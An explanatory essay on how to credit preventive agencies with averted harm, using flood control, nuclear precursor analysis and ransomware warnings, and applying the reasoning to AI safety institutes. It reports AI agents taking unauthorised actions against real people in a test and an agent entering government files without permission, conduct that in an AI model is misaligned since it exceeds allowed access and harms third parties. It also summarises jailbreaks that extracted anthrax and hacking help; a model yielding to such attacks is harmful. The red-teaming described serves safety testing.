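# Crediting risk reduction to public agencies whose main product is prevented harm

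## Why averted harm leaves no record

Some public agencies exist mainly to prevent harm. Flood authorities build levees, health agencies watch for outbreaks, police units look for terrorist plots, and since 2023 a number of governments have set up AI safety institutes, which test advanced AI models and research their risks. When such an agency succeeds, the result is an event that never takes place. Unlike a passport office, which can report how many passports it issued, a flood authority can report how many levees it built but not how many floods they prevented.

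Crediting such an agency means saying how much its work reduced risk, which is the fall in the probability of a harm, multiplied by the size of the harm where that can be estimated. If a hypothetical agency lowers the yearly chance of a £10 billion flood from 2% to 1%, the reduction is worth £100 million a year on average, but nobody will see that £100 million in any year. Any actual saving would come from a single £10 billion flood not happening, and nobody could identify the year in which it would have happened.

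For more than a decade after the attacks of September 2001, the New York police kept two deputy commissioners and over a thousand officers on counter-terrorism. The city had several near misses and a number of discovered plots, but recorded no terrorist attack. In *An Ounce of Prevention Is Worth.... a Pound of Measurement Challenges*, Smith (2014) asked whether that made the programme a success and whether a new mayor should keep paying for it, and neither question has an obvious answer.

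Accounting habits add to the problem, even where the harm is common and measured in dollars. According to the Program Integrity Alliance's *Prioritizing Prevention* (2026), a white paper on fraud against US public programmes, federal agencies prefer to pay claims first and chase the fraudulent ones afterwards, because anti-fraud policy is usually judged by how much money is recovered. Accounts record recovered money as an inflow but don't record money that prevention kept from being lost, although *Prioritizing Prevention* reasonably insists that this saving is just as real.

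### Two paradoxes with one name

The preparedness paradox is that successful prevention makes a threat look as if it was never serious. Acid rain and the thinning of the ozone layer both eased after governments acted against them. In 2022 the American commentator Matt Walsh took the lack of public discussion of these problems as a sign that neither had been worth worrying about. The year 2000 computer problem has a similar reputation. This mistake can make a later disaster worse. When a levee holds for decades, people come to believe that the land behind it is free of floods, so they build houses there. When the levee eventually fails, the flood does more damage than the river would have done if the levee had never been built.

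Writers often call this the "prevention paradox", but the term originally referred to a paradox that the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose described in 1981, in which a measure that greatly benefits a population may offer little to each member of it. Suppose ten million people take a pill that lowers their yearly chance of a heart attack from 3 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000 (invented figures again). The pill prevents 10,000 heart attacks a year, yet each person taking it has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of benefiting that year. The paradox arises because most cases can come from the many people at low risk. The risk of Down syndrome rises with the mother's age, for example, but most babies with the condition have younger mothers, because younger mothers have most of the babies. A programme that targets only high-risk people will therefore miss most of the cases.

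In Rose's prevention paradox, the individual who sees a small benefit and the health ministry that sees a large one, often in its own statistics, can both be right. The preparedness paradox involves a mistake about how dangerous the threat was. During the COVID-19 pandemic, people questioned the restrictions because the predicted wave of infections had not come. Commentators called that reaction the prevention paradox too, and the term is now used for both.

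### Rare harms and unseen harms

A harm can be missing from the record because it seldom happens, or because it happens often but goes unnoticed. *Five Methods for Measuring Unobserved Events* (Whitley 2012) covers the second kind. Whitley, a former executive at the US Department of Homeland Security, points out that people who evade taxes or smuggle drugs don't want to be caught, and that these crimes have no direct victim with a reason to call the police. The report's foreword distinguishes these events from infrequent ones, such as terrorist attacks.

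With enough effort, an agency can estimate the rate of tax evasion; surveys and covert tests are among Whitley's five methods. But if an attack comes once in fifty years, no survey will find more attacks to count.

Agencies that cannot observe the harm they prevent tend to count something related. Police forces count arrests. US border officials counted the people they apprehended. According to a 2011 study by the research organisation RAND, quoted by Whitley, they attributed rises in apprehensions at checkpoints to better operations and falls to deterrence. On that reading, no figure could have counted against them, and a claim of credit is worthless if no possible finding could disprove it. The department also planned to judge a multi-billion-dollar border programme by the number of "miles under effective control", but it never defined the term objectively and eventually dropped the measure.

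In *Bureaucracy* (1989), the political scientist James Q. Wilson offered a more general way to sort agencies. He divided them into four types, based on whether managers can observe the work their staff do and whether they can observe what that work achieves.

| | Managers can observe the results | Managers cannot observe the results |
|---|---|---|
| **Managers can observe the work** | Production agency (a tax office) | Procedural agency (an army in peacetime) |
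| **Managers cannot observe the work** | Craft agency (an army at war) | Coping agency (a school, a police patrol) |

The army appears twice in Wilson's scheme. In peacetime its generals can watch every exercise, but they cannot watch an enemy decide against an invasion. In wartime they lose sight of much of what the soldiers do but soon learn whether it worked. Preventive agencies mostly fall into the procedural or coping category. Wilson expected managers of procedural agencies to focus on whether staff followed the rules, because that is the one thing they can check. An inspectorate that reports 400 completed inspections without knowing how many accidents they prevented fits that expectation.

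### What a quiet record is worth

A run of years without disaster has to be very long to show whether an agency reduces risk. Suppose the years are independent and the chances stay fixed for the agency that is supposed to cut the yearly chance of disaster from 2% to 1%. The probability of ten quiet years in a row is 0.99¹⁰, or 0.904, if the agency works, and 0.98¹⁰, or 0.817, if it does nothing.

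Dividing the first number by the second gives a likelihood ratio of 1.11. This ratio is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Multiplying the odds on the claim by the ratio gives the new odds. After a decade of complete success, someone who began at even odds, a 50% belief that the agency works, should move to odds of 1.11 to 1, a belief of about 53%.

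A likelihood ratio of 10 would be respectable evidence. Each quiet year multiplies the ratio by 0.99/0.98, or about 1.0102, so reaching 10 takes roughly 227 quiet years. Even if an agency removed the risk completely, ten quiet years would produce a ratio of only 1.22, and reaching 10 would take about 114 years.

A disaster shifts the odds that the agency works far more than a quiet year does. If the annual chance of a disaster is 1% when the agency works and 2% when it doesn't, one disaster halves those odds, and it takes about 68 quiet years to restore them. Even if the agency does exactly what it promised, it has nearly a 10% chance of a disaster within its first decade.

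The calculation so far took the 2% annual risk for granted, and questioning it reveals the preparedness paradox in numerical form. A sceptic may think that the danger was never more than 0.1% a year, with or without an agency. Ten quiet years would then have a probability of 0.990, higher than if the agency had halved a 2% risk or left it unchanged. An observer might start by giving equal probability to three accounts: a real threat that the agency halved, a real threat that it left unchanged, and a threat that hardly existed. After ten quiet years, the probabilities are about 33%, 30% and 37%. The observer's belief that the agency helped has barely changed, while the sceptic's account has gained roughly what the second account lost. The reasoning is sound, because a quiet decade is slightly better evidence for a small threat than for a well-managed large one.

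A reduction in harm is much easier to detect when the harm is frequent. If house fires in a city fall from 200 a year to 100, the drop is clear within a year, because chance alone would move the yearly figure by only about 14 either way. Someone still has to show that the fire service caused the drop, rather than, say, a change in the price of smoke alarms.

### Why governments spend too little on it

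Preventive agencies get their money from politicians, who depend on voters. To study how voters respond to this kind of spending, Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, matched federal disaster spending to votes in each US county for the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They separated relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood control works and earthquake planning, and totaled each over the three years before an election. They then regressed the incumbent party's share of each county's vote on both kinds of spending, disaster damage and the party's previous share. With fixed effects for county and year, the regression in effect compared each county with itself at other elections, after removing the national swing.

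Relief spending won votes, but preparedness spending did not. Raising relief from $1 to $10 per person in a county was associated with a gain of about 0.77 percentage points for the president's party, or roughly $27,000 of relief for each extra vote. The coefficient for preparedness spending was slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Healy and Malhotra also estimated how much damage preparedness prevents, since voters would have good reason not to reward it if it didn't work. Counties that had received 1% more preparedness money over the previous two election cycles suffered about 0.105% less damage in the current one. With average damage of $47 billion a cycle, this comes to $7.37 of damage avoided per dollar spent, within a single cycle. Counting later cycles as well, with 4% interest and 6% yearly depreciation of the works, they estimate about $15. These figures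 are uncertain. The standard error on the 0.105 allows anything from about $1.60 to $13 for the single-cycle figure, and Healy and Malhotra note that it is an average over projects already built, so the next project would probably return less. Still, the government was spending $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness over the period, and it is hard to believe that this was the right mix.

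The reason voters behave this way is less clear. One explanation Healy and Malhotra list is that voters can see a relief cheque but not what the storm would have done without the flood wall. The study did not test this explanation directly, but it found evidence against some others. Voters ignored preparedness projects even when a single administration started and finished them, so confusion over which president deserved the credit is probably not the cause. They ignored large projects as much as small ones. They rewarded only relief paid directly to individuals; relief paid to communities, such as money for clearing debris, won no votes. Clearing debris is highly visible, so invisibility cannot fully explain the result, and some of the effect may be that people like receiving money. Only 0.4% of preparedness spending went to individuals, too little to tell whether voters would have rewarded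 it in that form.

Disasters draw attention to prevention for a while. In late 2006, a year after Hurricane Katrina, 30% of New Orleans residents named repairs to the levees and pumps as one of their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of the city's voters put hurricane protection first. The two polls asked somewhat different questions, but the difference in wording is unlikely to explain the whole drop.

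*Preventing Prevention* (Gailmard and Patty, 2019) uses a formal model of elections to show that governments can underinvest in disaster prevention even when voters are fully rational. In the model, politicians know their own motives but voters do not. As a result, voters can be certain that incumbents spend less on prevention than is good for the public and still re-elect them at very high rates.

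An example simpler than the model illustrates how hidden motives could do this. Suppose some politicians want flood walls because floods are dangerous, and others want them because a friend owns the construction firm. Voters see only the bill. If honest politicians keep their spending low to avoid suspicion, a large bill suggests that a politician is helping a friend, and voters are right to vote that politician out. Honest politicians know this, so they do keep their spending low. Voters know they are getting too few flood walls, but a challenger would face the same suspicion and also keep spending low.

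The two accounts suggest different remedies. If voters don't understand what prevention is worth, the remedy is to tell them about the $15. In the model, voters already know this, so telling them again changes nothing. They lack a way to distinguish useful spending from self-serving spending, and credible evidence of what a particular programme achieved would give them one. The county election results fit either account.

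### Counterfactual, attribution and contribution

Crediting an agency with preventing harm means comparing what happened with a counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the agency or without the particular action being judged. These are different comparisons. Without its flood authority, a town might have had no levees at all, but if the authority had only skipped last year's repairs, the levees would have been slightly worse.

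Attribution means saying how much of an outcome an actor caused. If a flood did £40 million of damage and would have done £100 million without the levee, the £60 million difference is attributable to the levee. A contribution claim is a specific, testable statement that an agency's action helped to bring about a stated result, such as "the authority's repairs in March helped to keep the river out of the hospital in November". It can be true even if the weather forecasters and the hospital's own staff helped too, and it doesn't divide the credit among them. It needs less evidence than attribution because nobody has to estimate how much damage there would have been without the agency's action.

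Healy and Malhotra could try to attribute averted harm to preparedness because they had thousands of counties that were prepared to different degrees, and in 95% of their county-election observations at least one disaster had done $50,000 or more in damage. The less prepared counties stood in for what would have happened to the others with less preparation. An agency that guards a whole country against one rare event has no such comparison group.

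### What an AI safety institute does

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and researches their risks, usually without power to block a release. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes itself as a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in funding. It tests leading models before and after release, briefs the British and allied governments on what the models can do, and funds outside research. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), will receive about $10 million this year, according to a 2026 New York Times report carried by The Indian Express.

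Much of the testing concerns safeguards, the measures a developer (a company that builds and releases advanced AI models) uses to stop its model from helping with harmful requests. The same report describes four of AISI's experts trying to get a chatbot to give instructions for making anthrax. It refused at first. They then used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts, until it produced a list of materials and a step-by-step recipe. In another test, the team took about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model. AISI passes such findings to the developer, which tries to fix the flaw and reports back. According to the report, the institute has found major gaps in every leading model it has tested.

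AISI cannot order developers to fix a problem. The Indian Express notes that it has no regulatory power and that its researchers are not told how developers train their top models. AISI also shares much of its research only with certain agencies and companies.

Nearly every difficulty described so far applies to such a body. The worst harms it tries to prevent, such as an attack with a biological weapon, are rare. Lesser harms may be common but unseen, since a criminal who gets useful hacking advice from a chatbot has no reason to mention it. In Wilson's terms, AISI looks like a procedural agency to its own managers, who can observe the tests but not the attacks they prevent. It looks more like a coping agency to the public, who can't see much of the testing either. Any prevented harm also depends on the developer, which decides whether to act on a finding. The developer may have already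 known about the flaw, or might have found and fixed it a week later without help.

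## Stating the claim and what it is compared with

No finding could disprove the claim that an agency "made us safer", and official claims about AI safety institutes are often nearly as vague. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) says that AISI's work "strengthens safeguards in real systems". The AI minister Kanishka Narayan, quoted in Computer Weekly, said the government works with developers to "find vulnerabilities and fix them before they are widely used". Narayan's claim is better because it includes an action and a rough deadline that someone could check. But neither claim identifies a harm that became less likely, so the institute could take credit for whichever outcome turned out well. If hacking rose next year but nobody attempted a biological attack, for example, it could take credit for the absence of biological attacks.

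A testable claim that an agency prevented harm specifies the harm, the agency's action, the period, the population that would have suffered the harm, and a comparison with what would have happened without the action.

The following case and its figures are invented. An institute tests a new model shortly before release and finds a way of phrasing requests that bypasses the safeguard against helping with biological weapons. It reports the flaw, and the developer fixes it before release. The institute could then claim that its report lowered the chance that someone would use the model in a serious biological attack anywhere in the world during the model's first year, compared with the chance if the institute had not tested it.

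This claim could be wrong if the developer already had the flaw on its list of things to fix, if the fix fails when someone rewords the request, or if nobody without the institute's special access would ever have found the flaw.

The choice of period and population can change the answer a great deal. People use the model all over the world, so the fix protects people in every country. A Treasury official who counts only British residents will calculate a much smaller benefit. The Cabinet Office's evaluation strategy for 2026 to 2030 accordingly includes the question of how effects vary between groups, places and times.

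### Producing a fix and making a difference

In the invented case, the institute clearly produced the fix. Whether it made a difference depends on what the developer would have done without the report. Pre-emption occurs when one actor produces a result that another would have produced anyway. If the developer's own staff would have found the flaw the day before release, the institute saved the developer some work but did not reduce the risk to the public.

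Suppose instead that the developer would have found the flaw 30 days after release. The institute then brought the fix forward, and it deserves credit for the 30 days during which the flaw would have been open to the public. If an open flaw carries a 5% yearly chance of leading to a serious misuse, the reduction in risk is

0.05 × 30/365 ≈ 0.0041,

or about 0.4 percentage points. An institute that ignored the developer's own testing and claimed the full year's 5% would overstate its effect twelvefold. The 5% must also be the chance that the flaw adds. If an attacker could have got the same help elsewhere, the figure should be lower.

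Nobody will know that the true number was 30 days. An evaluator might think there was a 50% chance that the developer would have found the flaw before release, a 30% chance that it would have taken until 30 days after release, and a 20% chance that the flaw would have stayed open all year. The expected credit is then 0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.41 + 0.2 × 5, or about 1.1 percentage points. Nearly 90% of that comes from the last case. The credit therefore depends mostly on the chance that everyone else would have missed the flaw for a long time, which evaluators usually have to ask experts to estimate.

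Other parts of government have dealt with this problem for years. British officials call the difference a policy makes its "additionality". The official definition quoted in the *Additionality Guide* (2014) covers activity that would not have happened without the policy and activity that happens earlier because of it. Officials call activity that would have happened anyway "deadweight". The UK government's *The Additionality of Housing Supply Interventions* found that deadweight in the housing projects it studied mainly concerned the timing and type of development. Schemes that pay for cuts in carbon emissions must also avoid paying for cuts that would have happened anyway. Australia's Climate Change Authority concluded that nobody can determine additionality with certainty, because doing so involves a prediction, and that it will always take some judgment.

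### Choosing the comparison

The figure of 30 days is based on a comparison with a world without the institute. A budget-holder may need a different comparison, which can change how much credit is given for the same fix. The figures below are also invented.

| Comparison | What happens to the flaw | Credit (percentage points) | Decision it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| No institute | The developer finds it 30 days after release | 0.41 | Whether to keep the institute |
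| A smaller institute | The institute still tests this model and reports the flaw before release | 0 | How much money to give the institute |
| Someone else does the work | A private testing firm finds it 10 days after release | 0.14 | Who should do the testing |
| The institute does the work later | The institute gets access only at release and finds it 20 days later | 0.27 | Whether to pay for earlier or faster testing |

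Without the institute, developers would still test their own models. They might test more carefully because they couldn't rely on a government team to do it, or less carefully because they wouldn't fear being embarrassed by one. The Office of Management and Budget's *Performance Measurement Challenges and Strategies* (2003), a guide for managers of US federal programmes, suggests comparing a programme's results with those from an earlier time or a region without its funding. Neither comparison helps much here, because the models of early 2023, before AISI existed, were far weaker than today's, and the leading developers release much the same models in most countries.

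Finance ministries trim or expand agencies more often than they abolish them, so they usually need to compare an agency with a smaller version of itself. A well-run institute whose budget is cut will drop its least valuable tests first. If it finds 20 serious flaws a year and would find 18 with a quarter less money, the last quarter of its budget pays for finding two. Using the average for the whole budget would overstate this as five.

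CAISI, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has about one-eighth of AISI's budget, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). Its record does not show what an institute of that size would achieve alone, because CAISI works alongside AISI and can learn from it.

It matters who else could do AISI's work, because AISI is far from the only tester. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes AISI's work on the company's safeguards against biological misuse and adds that other testing of those safeguards had taken more than 5,000 hours. If a government institute is compared with other testers, it earns credit only for what it does better or sooner than they would. AISI seems to accept this. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* says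 that its staff focused on areas where government has special expertise, such as national security, and where they would not duplicate work done elsewhere.

Whichever comparison an evaluator picks, it is best to write it down before the work starts. The UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions*, written for departments that use AI themselves, recommends documenting exactly what "business as usual" consists of before anything changes. An institute could do this by asking the developer, before each test, what it has already tested and what it plans to test next. If the institute asks only after it has reported a flaw, the developer's staff may sincerely believe that they would have found the flaw anyway.

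### From a test to less harm

A theory of change is the chain of steps, with its assumptions, by which an agency's work is supposed to reduce harm. The Office of Management and Budget recommends choosing measures of success by asking "Why?" about each activity until the answer is something the public cares about. For example, an institute that tests AI models reports the flaws it finds so that developers fix them. The fixes are supposed to strengthen safeguards, so that fewer people succeed in misusing the models and less harm follows.

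| Link | Assumption | Usual evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Test to finding | The test resembles what a real attacker would try | Test logs |
| Finding to report | The institute can tell the developer in time | A dated report |
| Report to fix | The developer is willing and able to act | The developer's records of changes |
| Fix to stronger safeguard | The fix also stops variations on the reported attack | Repeat tests |
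| Stronger safeguard to fewer successful misuses | Attackers could have used the flaw and will not simply switch to another model | Some usage data, mostly inference |
| Fewer successful misuses to less harm | Some of those misuses would have led to real damage | Expert judgment |

OpenAI's account provides good evidence for the early links. In July 2025 CAISI began testing ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, and found two new vulnerabilities. Its team at first thought an attacker could not exploit them, but then combined them with a technique for hijacking AI agents, and the combined attack worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker take control of the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of hearing about it. That speed makes it very likely that CAISI's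 report caused the fix, but it doesn't show how long the vulnerabilities would have stayed open without CAISI.

AISI's work with OpenAI also provides some evidence for the fourth link, from a fix to a stronger safeguard. From May 2025, AISI attacked prototypes of OpenAI's biological safeguards, OpenAI strengthened them, and AISI attacked again. AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports. By the end, AISI needed sophisticated techniques to find an attack that worked across the whole system, and its attempts set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned an ordinary user for the same attempts. OpenAI has a commercial interest in describing its safeguards this way, but AISI also judged them substantially stronger than before.

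OpenAI made all these fixes voluntarily. The AI Security Institute itself has described developers as "ultimately responsible for the safety of their models".

The evidence is much weaker for the steps that involve attackers. Unlike real attackers, AISI's testers could read the reasoning of OpenAI's safety monitors and did not risk being banned, because OpenAI had switched off its system for banning accounts. Without these advantages, other testers would have been less likely to find the same flaws, which raises AISI's credit, but so would attackers, which lowers it.

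Attackers can also switch models. The AI Security Institute found that two recent open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, performed about as well on hacking tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Fixing a flaw in a closed model may therefore keep that level of hacking help from attackers for only a few months. In a claim about hacking, credit should end when an equally capable open model appears or when the developer would have found the flaw, whichever comes first.

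The final link, from misuse to harm, needs an account of how an attacker would get from a chatbot's answer to an attack. AISI's staff acknowledge in *Early lessons* that they cannot turn test results into risk assessments without detailed modelling of this kind. They add that such modelling often requires highly sensitive information about how to cause harm, which makes it hard for outsiders to check.

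Suppose an evaluator is 95% confident in each of the first four links and 50% confident in each of the last two, assuming each time that the earlier links held. The probability that the whole chain held is then 0.95⁴ × 0.5², or about 20%. Even if perfect records made the first four links certain, it would rise only to 25%. HM Treasury's *Magenta Book Test and Learn Annex* gives priority to testing the most uncertain or risky assumptions, which for an institute are usually the ones about attackers. Agencies will be tempted to focus on the early links instead, because those are much easier to document.

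### Advice and standards

An institute can also reduce harm without a developer fixing anything. The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* lists three routes to impact: working with developers, informing governments about the risks, and turning findings into standards and best practices. The last two routes follow a second theory of change, in which a finding leads to a briefing or a draft standard, which changes a decision and, through it, what companies or public bodies do.

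In December 2026 AISI published a test in which two OpenAI models broke into a well-defended simulated company network in every completed run. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026), the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published a companion post urging organisations to revisit their risk assessments. The test is clearly linked to the advice, but the advice reduces harm only if it leads organisations to improve their defences sooner than they otherwise would have. The test was also easier than a real attack in some ways, because AISI had disabled the models' safeguards and the simulated company had no security staff to respond.

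Advice to ministers is harder to judge, because ministers listen to many people. In November 2026 AISI's directors warned in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them, though they called this highly uncertain. Burnham quoted the letter to a parliamentary committee. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) reports that on the same day he announced a new Cabinet committee on AI and promised to seek an international agreement during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027.

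Burnham had also spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind two days earlier. The week before, a cyberattack had forced services at the work and pensions ministry offline, and he said there was evidence that AI had assisted it, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. He might have set up the committee without the letter. The announcement also mentions £500 million from the Budget for testing AI, improving cyber defences and protecting public services. That money cannot be credited to the letter, because the Budget came first, although earlier briefings from AISI may have helped. A falsifiable claim would be that the letter led Burnham to create the committee in November, and that without it he would have done so months later or not at all.

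Standards can influence developers whose models the institute never tests, so they could have a larger effect than any single fix. But a standard that only describes what developers already do will change very little.

### Subtracting the harm an agency causes

An agency's credit should be net of any harm it causes. The Cabinet Office's strategy includes unintended costs in its definition of value for money, and an AI safety institute could cause several.

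AISI's testing could give false reassurance. Its staff wrote in *Early lessons* that the science of testing was too young for anyone to certify a system as safe, but a developer might still treat a clean result as a certificate and cut back its own testing. Testing could also delay a release. AISI's most intensive tests can take several weeks, and if a developer chooses to wait for the results, users go without the new model or keep using an older one whose safeguards may be worse.

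In the invented case, suppose the developer becomes less careful after the institute's test and misses another flaw, which adds 0.10 percentage points of risk. Suppose also that the test delays the release by two weeks, during which people keep using an older model that carries an extra 2% yearly chance of serious misuse. The delay then adds 0.02 × 14/365, or about 0.08 percentage points. Subtracting both amounts reduces the institute's net credit from 0.41 to 0.23 points.

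Testing can also create risks of its own. The AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Incident Report* states that in 10 of 122 runs of one test in July 2026, AI agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations, although AISI later said that no real-world harm resulted. The risk of such accidents should count against the institute even when they do no damage, because it gets credit for lowering the chance of attacks that might never have happened.

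### Inflated claims

Some claims have all five parts and are still exaggerated, usually because the comparison is a worst case. An institute might assume that nobody else would have found the flaw, or that any misuse would have been the worst imaginable. If one serious biological misuse in a hundred would cause a pandemic, the 0.41 percentage points of avoided risk in the invented case include only about a 1 in 24,000 chance of having prevented one. That reduction may still be worth a lot of money because pandemics are so costly, but it doesn't justify saying that the institute prevented a pandemic.

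Agencies also present their outputs as prevented harm. The Office of Management and Budget gives the example of the US Coast Guard's work against drug smuggling, where more seizures might suggest more success. Suppose smugglers send 100 tonnes one year and the Coast Guard seizes 10, and the next year they send 200 tonnes and it seizes 15. Seizures have risen by half, but the amount getting through has more than doubled, from 90 tonnes to 185. A count of flaws reported to AI developers has the same weakness. It could rise because testers have improved or because new models have more flaws.

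## Finding evidence of harm that did not happen

A serious accident usually happens only when several things go wrong together. For each accident, there are many occasions when only some of them go wrong, and these near misses leave records even if the accident never happens. An agency can count them and, if it has a good model of how accidents happen, estimate how close each one came to becoming an accident.

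### Near misses

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects American nuclear power plants, has done this for decades. It set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme in summer 1979, shortly after the accident at Three Mile Island. According to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004), the main aim was to estimate the combined risk from all operating plants over a given period. Through the programme, the NRC looks for events that could have led to core damage, in which reactor fuel overheats because cooling has failed.

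When a plant suffers a disturbance, such as losing its outside power supply, NRC staff enter everything that failed into a risk model, which lists the combinations of failures that lead to core damage. The model gives the probability that enough of the remaining equipment would have failed too. Equipment that worked on the day keeps its ordinary chance of failing, because otherwise the calculated probability would be zero for every event short of an accident.

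At other times staff discover that a piece of safety equipment had been broken for a while, although nothing had called on it. They then calculate how much the fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted. Suppose a broken pump raises a plant's yearly chance of core damage from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, and it stays broken for 30 days (invented figures). The increase is

(0.001 − 0.00001) × 30/365 ≈ 0.00008,

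or about 1 in 12,000.

The NRC calls an event a precursor if the result is at least 1 in a million, and a significant precursor if it is at least 1 in 1,000. The broken pump would be a precursor but not a significant one. For disturbances, the NRC sometimes uses a higher threshold for precursors so that staff concentrate on the more serious events. That threshold is the probability of core damage if the plant permanently loses its normal supply of cooling water and its condenser while all its safety equipment works.

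The most alarming early case was a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in 1975. A worker looking for air leaks with a candle set fire to the material around some electrical cables, and the fire disabled much of the equipment that cooled the reactor. Staff improvised with other pumps and power supplies and prevented damage to the core. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors* points out that nobody had tested those pumps and supplies as thoroughly as proper safety equipment, and that the workers had little time. In 1982 the NRC put the chance of core damage at 39% if another fire disabled that much equipment. That is 390 times the threshold for a significant precursor, but the fire would not appear in a count of core-damage accidents.

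Precursors are also common enough to count. The NRC documented 138 in one decade. If a regulator halved that number, the drop would be obvious, because chance would move a decade's total by only about 12 either way. Detecting the same improvement from accidents could take centuries, as the earlier calculation with quiet years showed.

A fall in precursors still doesn't show who caused it, since plant operators have their own reasons to avoid accidents. The probabilities are also only as good as the risk model, and the results will omit any type of accident that nobody put in it. The NRC also partly assesses its own performance. Its target was no more than one significant precursor a year in 1999 and later became zero, and its own staff calculate whether an event counts as significant. Plant operators can review the analysis of any event that scores 1 in 10,000 or more, but they too would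 prefer a low score.

AI safety institutes have data they could use in a similar way. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, call AISI "highly effective", partly because it has found dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release. Each resembles the broken pump, a fault found before it caused harm. But the count treats trivial and dangerous flaws equally, and nobody has a model of AI misuse as detailed as the NRC's models of reactors. An institute could at least record which other safeguards would have had to fail for each flaw to cause harm, such as the developer's monitoring or its system for banning accounts, and sort the flaws into rough bands of risk.

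The UK government plans to examine how to identify and report "near miss incidents" involving AI, according to Eastern Eye's *Kanishka Narayan calls for stronger UK cyber defences against AI threats*. One recent event that might qualify involved an OpenAI agent that got into files on an Australian government website without permission. The Australian government said no personal medical records were known to have been accessed. To judge how close this came to a serious breach, an investigator would need to find out why the agent didn't access those records. If a working access control stopped it, the event was much less worrying than if the agent never tried.

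### Harms stopped partway

A ransomware gang usually gets into a network some time before it encrypts or steals anything, typically hours to days, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) tries to warn victims in that time. Security researchers and companies send it tips about early intrusions, and its field staff contact the victims and tell them how to respond. CISA sent more than 1,200 such warnings in 2023. Cybersecurity Dive reports that over 150 went to healthcare organisations.

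When CISA warns an organisation that an intruder is already inside its network, the case is much better evidence of prevented harm than a quiet year. It has a named victim and a date, so the preparedness paradox, in which successful prevention makes the threat look exaggerated, hardly applies. According to SecurityWeek, many of the first 60 or so organisations that CISA warned stopped the attack before losing any data.

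It is hard to say how many of the organisations CISA warned would otherwise have lost data. Some would have noticed the intruder themselves, and in other cases the researcher who tipped off CISA could have phoned the victim directly. Some warnings also achieve nothing, because the organisation doesn't believe them or reacts too slowly. And a gang that loses one victim may attack another, in which case the warning only moved the harm.

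SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, reports that CISA had sent more than 4,300 warnings since late 2022, potentially preventing an estimated $9 billion of damage, or about $2.1 million per warning. If only a quarter of the warnings prevented an attack, each of those would have had to avert about $8.4 million of damage on average, which seems high for a programme that warns many schools. CISA gave a much vaguer estimate when the total stood at 3,300, putting the likely savings at "hundreds of millions to billions of dollars". The reliability of the $9 billion estimate depends on the assumed share of warnings that prevented an attack, so readers need to know that share.

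CISA could estimate this by comparing victims it reached quickly with victims it reached late. Suppose 10% of organisations warned within an hour go on to lose data, against 40% of those warned a day later because the tip arrived at a weekend (these figures are also invented). Prompt warnings would then prevent data loss at about 30 more organisations in every 100 than late warnings. The comparison assumes that gangs don't save their worst attacks for weekends, but they might well do so.

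An AI safety institute that tests unreleased models can't point to interrupted attacks, because attackers don't have the models yet. It might be able to when it finds a flaw in a model already on sale, because the developer could search its logs for anyone who had exploited the same flaw. A match would show that the threat was real and when the misuse began. If the logs were complete and contained no match, the institute should lower its estimate of how quickly attackers find such flaws.

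### Estimating what nobody sees

Near misses and interrupted attacks come to light only if somebody notices them. Whitley's five methods estimate the rest. The table gives a law enforcement example of each method, with a possible equivalent for an AI safety institute.

| Method | Use in law enforcement | Possible use for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Administrative records | Estimating border crossings from how often officers catch the same people again | Checking how often banned users come back under new accounts |
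| Surveys | Asking people about crimes they never reported | Asking companies about AI-assisted attacks they kept quiet |
| Inspections and audits | Auditing tax returns picked at random | Reviewing a random sample of a developer's conversation logs |
| Experiments | Sending undercover testers through a checkpoint | Sending disguised harmful requests to a released model |
| Technical measurement | Counting crossings with cameras and sensors | Running automated detectors over a model's traffic |

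The records method relies on data an agency already has, which limits what the agency can estimate. Whitley's example uses the US Border Patrol's figures on repeat offenders. Suppose officers send 1,000 people back across the border and later catch 400 of them trying again. If all 1,000 tried once more, the chance of being caught is 40%, so 40,000 arrests in a year imply about 100,000 attempts. If only 800 tried again, the chance is 50%, and the same number of arrests implies about 80,000 attempts. The estimate depends on how many people gave up, which the records don't show.

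Random selection matters just as much for audits. Tax inspectors who audit only suspicious returns learn how good they are at spotting suspicious returns, but they need a random sample to learn how much evasion there is. Similarly, a developer that reads only the conversations its detectors have flagged won't find out what the detectors miss.

Biologists estimate animal populations with a related method that would be especially useful to an AI safety institute. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and see how many of the next catch are marked. Suppose an institute and a developer search the same model separately. The institute finds 20 flaws and the developer finds 30, with 12 on both lists. The developer has found 60% of the institute's flaws. If it has also found 60% of all the flaws, there are 50 in total. Together they found 38, which leaves about 12 that nobody has found.

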